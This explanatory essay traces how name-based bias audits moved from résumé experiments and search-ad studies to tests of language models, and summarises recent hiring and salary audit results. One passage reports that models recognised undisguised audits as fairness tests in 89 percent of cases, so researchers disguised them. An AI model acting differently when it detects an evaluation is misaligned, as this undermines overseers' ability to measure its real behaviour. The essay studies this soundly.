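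Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. Twelve gave Jewish characters jobs in finance more often than other characters, and all 23 steered non-binary characters towards the arts. The best models score almost perfectly on BBQ, an older multiple-choice test of bias, where they can recognise the stereotyped answer and avoid it. A single story about a Jewish banker is unobjectionable, and the stereotype shows only across thousands of stories. Filters on search suggestions likewise cannot catch a pattern spread over many acceptable suggestions. Telling the models not to use stereotyped characters reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

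### From résumés to language models

The name test comes from labour economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under names common among white Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. Employers called back about 9.7 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5 percent of those with Black-sounding names. Because they were assigned without regard to qualifications, the gap had to come from how employers reacted to the names.

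Sweeney took some of her first names from this experiment, so her study belongs to the same tradition. She tested an ad system instead of employers, and she controlled only the name, since she could not decide which companies advertised beside it.

Most researchers who later tested language models drew on the résumé experiments. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its technique as very similar to Bertrand and Mullainathan's, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which applies the test to medicine, also traces it to labour economics.

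A few sources document Sweeney's influence. One of them, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), an audit of ChatGPT's salary advice, calls her study early and influential but wrongly says that she controlled for actual arrest rates. The evidence for the influence of the Facebook study by Ali and colleagues is weaker. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) includes it in its reference list, but a citation alone does not show that a method was borrowed. The study's paired-ad design was also less useful for testing language models, because it controls for rivals' prices in an ad auction and language models hold no auction.

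### What the name audits found

Early audits of language models mostly found familiar biases. *What's in a Name?* (2024) reported that models gave less favourable advice about people whose names suggested they were women or members of a racial minority, and the least favourable advice about people whose names suggested they were Black women. This held across 42 versions of the question.

Later results are harder to summarise. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as hiring managers and decide whether to call an applicant. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs of applicants for real entry-level vacancies. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name sounded Black or white.

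The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, gave the two applicants the same answer in 94 percent of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it chose the applicant with the white-sounding name 953 times and the one with the Black-sounding name 443 times, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. This is about the same as the overall gap of 2.1 points that economists found when they sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. Gao and colleagues note that it exceeds the 1.6-point gap within employers in that experiment.

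No model released since 2023 significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues think that developers' safety training first overcorrected the bias and then, in the newest models, moved closer to neutral. That fits the results for the OpenAI models, but the study includes only one model from before 2024 and did not test the effect of training.

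Other recent studies also found that the old bias has weakened or reversed in many models. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found less racial and gender bias in newer models than in older ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés. All five gave higher average scores to candidates with women's names, although the difference for one model could have been due to chance.

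Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models, most of them several years old, to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six ethnic groups. In every model, the average estimate was between 1 and 3 percent higher for the male version. The wording also differed, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

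The two studies measured different decisions, so both can be right. A model may select more women for interviews and still recommend lower pay for them. An employer who checked only the interview decisions would miss the pay gap.

### Why the audits disagree

A test that compares Black names only with white ones can also find no bias even when adding either kind of name changes the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé with no name. One of Google's models rated an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. One of Anthropic's models rated some qualified applicants higher with any of these names than with none.

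Karvonen and Marks (2025), cited by Keita and colleagues, found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested how much an audit's design affects its result. They gave five recent models job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients, changing only the name. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and names from other groups remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

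This is good evidence that the models had no large bias of the kind tested, though they could have had a small one. Black applicants' ratings averaged 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, which was close to significant, and the ranking test for loans and patients could not rule out penalties as large as those in an earlier study. The results also depend on only 40 names and 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

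When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them as ties every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, they described it as a check for bias or fairness in 89 percent of cases. This doesn't show that they hid a preference, because they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the sensible answer when the applications are otherwise identical.

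Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality and balancing the names across many requests. The models stopped giving ties, and only 2 percent of their unprompted descriptions called it a fairness test. The disguised rankings showed no clear racial preference. The candidate listed first had an advantage about twice as large as the biggest racial difference, though the study was too small to be sure that it was really larger. Researchers who adapt Sweeney's name test for language models have to deal with models recognising the audit, a problem she did not face because Google's ad system could not have recognised her searches in this way.

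The older audits had another advantage, since they recorded what a working service showed. Sweeney saw the ads that anyone searching for those names might have seen. Researchers who audit a language model usually write the prompt themselves, but an employer's software may use a different prompt, add other data or pass the result to a person. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex and age. Name audits of general-purpose models offer little help in deciding such a case, and a test of Workday's own product would be much more useful.

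### How the cases entered the study of algorithmic bias

The search and advertising cases also reached language researchers through law and the social sciences. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Christian Sandvig and colleagues argued that researchers should test internet platforms as campaigners had long tested landlords and employers by sending them matched applicants. They described five designs for such tests, including automated queries and fake user accounts. Sweeney's study had already used repeated queries, and the simulated browsers that Datta and colleagues ran in Google's ad settings are an example of fake users. The article gave a common name and rationale to work that others had begun, and Leidinger and Rogers cite it when they place their own study in the tradition of auditing.

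*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, used the arrest ads as an example of software that may pick up prejudice from its users' clicks without anyone intending it. They doubted that American employment law could deal with such cases, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts something relevant to the job, and a model trained on past decisions may predict quite well. Facebook's later defence of its ad delivery as a matter of relevance raised a similar difficulty.

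Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) did most to bring biased search to general readers. Noble, a scholar of information studies, began with a search for "black girls" that returned pornography, and argued that search companies' commercial interests shape how they represent Black women. The book's cover shows suggestions for "why are black women so", including "angry" and "loud". Noble also objected that the UN Women campaign blamed the people who search and not the search engine. This is a stronger criticism than the complaint that the campaign had chosen its examples, because it disputes the idea that suggestions simply reflect what people think.

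The evidence in Noble's book is mostly individual searches made at particular times. Each search shows what Google presented to one person, so the evidence supports an argument about responsibility better than an estimate of how common such results were. Leidinger and Rogers still call the book seminal and use it to argue that tests should look at specific groups, because an average over all women or all Black people can hide how a model treats Black women.

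### Earlier and separate origins

Concern about biased software goes back more than twenty years before Sweeney searched for her own name. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a program used by St George's Hospital Medical School in London to sort applicants had marked down women and people with non-European names. Its designer had built it to reproduce the decisions of the school's own staff.

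In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished bias that a system takes from society, bias that comes from technical choices, and bias that emerges when people use a system in ways its designers did not expect. One of their examples was airline reservation software that listed some carriers' flights ahead of others'. Their categories fit the later cases well. A stereotype typed by many users comes from society, while the extra clicks a suggestion gets from being at the top of a list come from technical design. The cases of 2012 to 2019 added outside measurement of services that millions of people were using and that kept learning from those users.

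Research on bias in language technology also had a separate starting point in tests of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured stereotypes in embeddings by adapting the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Caliskan and colleagues replaced the reaction time with the distance between the words' numbers, and found that the embeddings reproduced many of the associations that people show.

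Some of their tests used names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, so these names reached language research independently of the arrest-ad study. Choenni and colleagues, who collected stereotypes from search engines, likewise began their review of earlier research with word embeddings.
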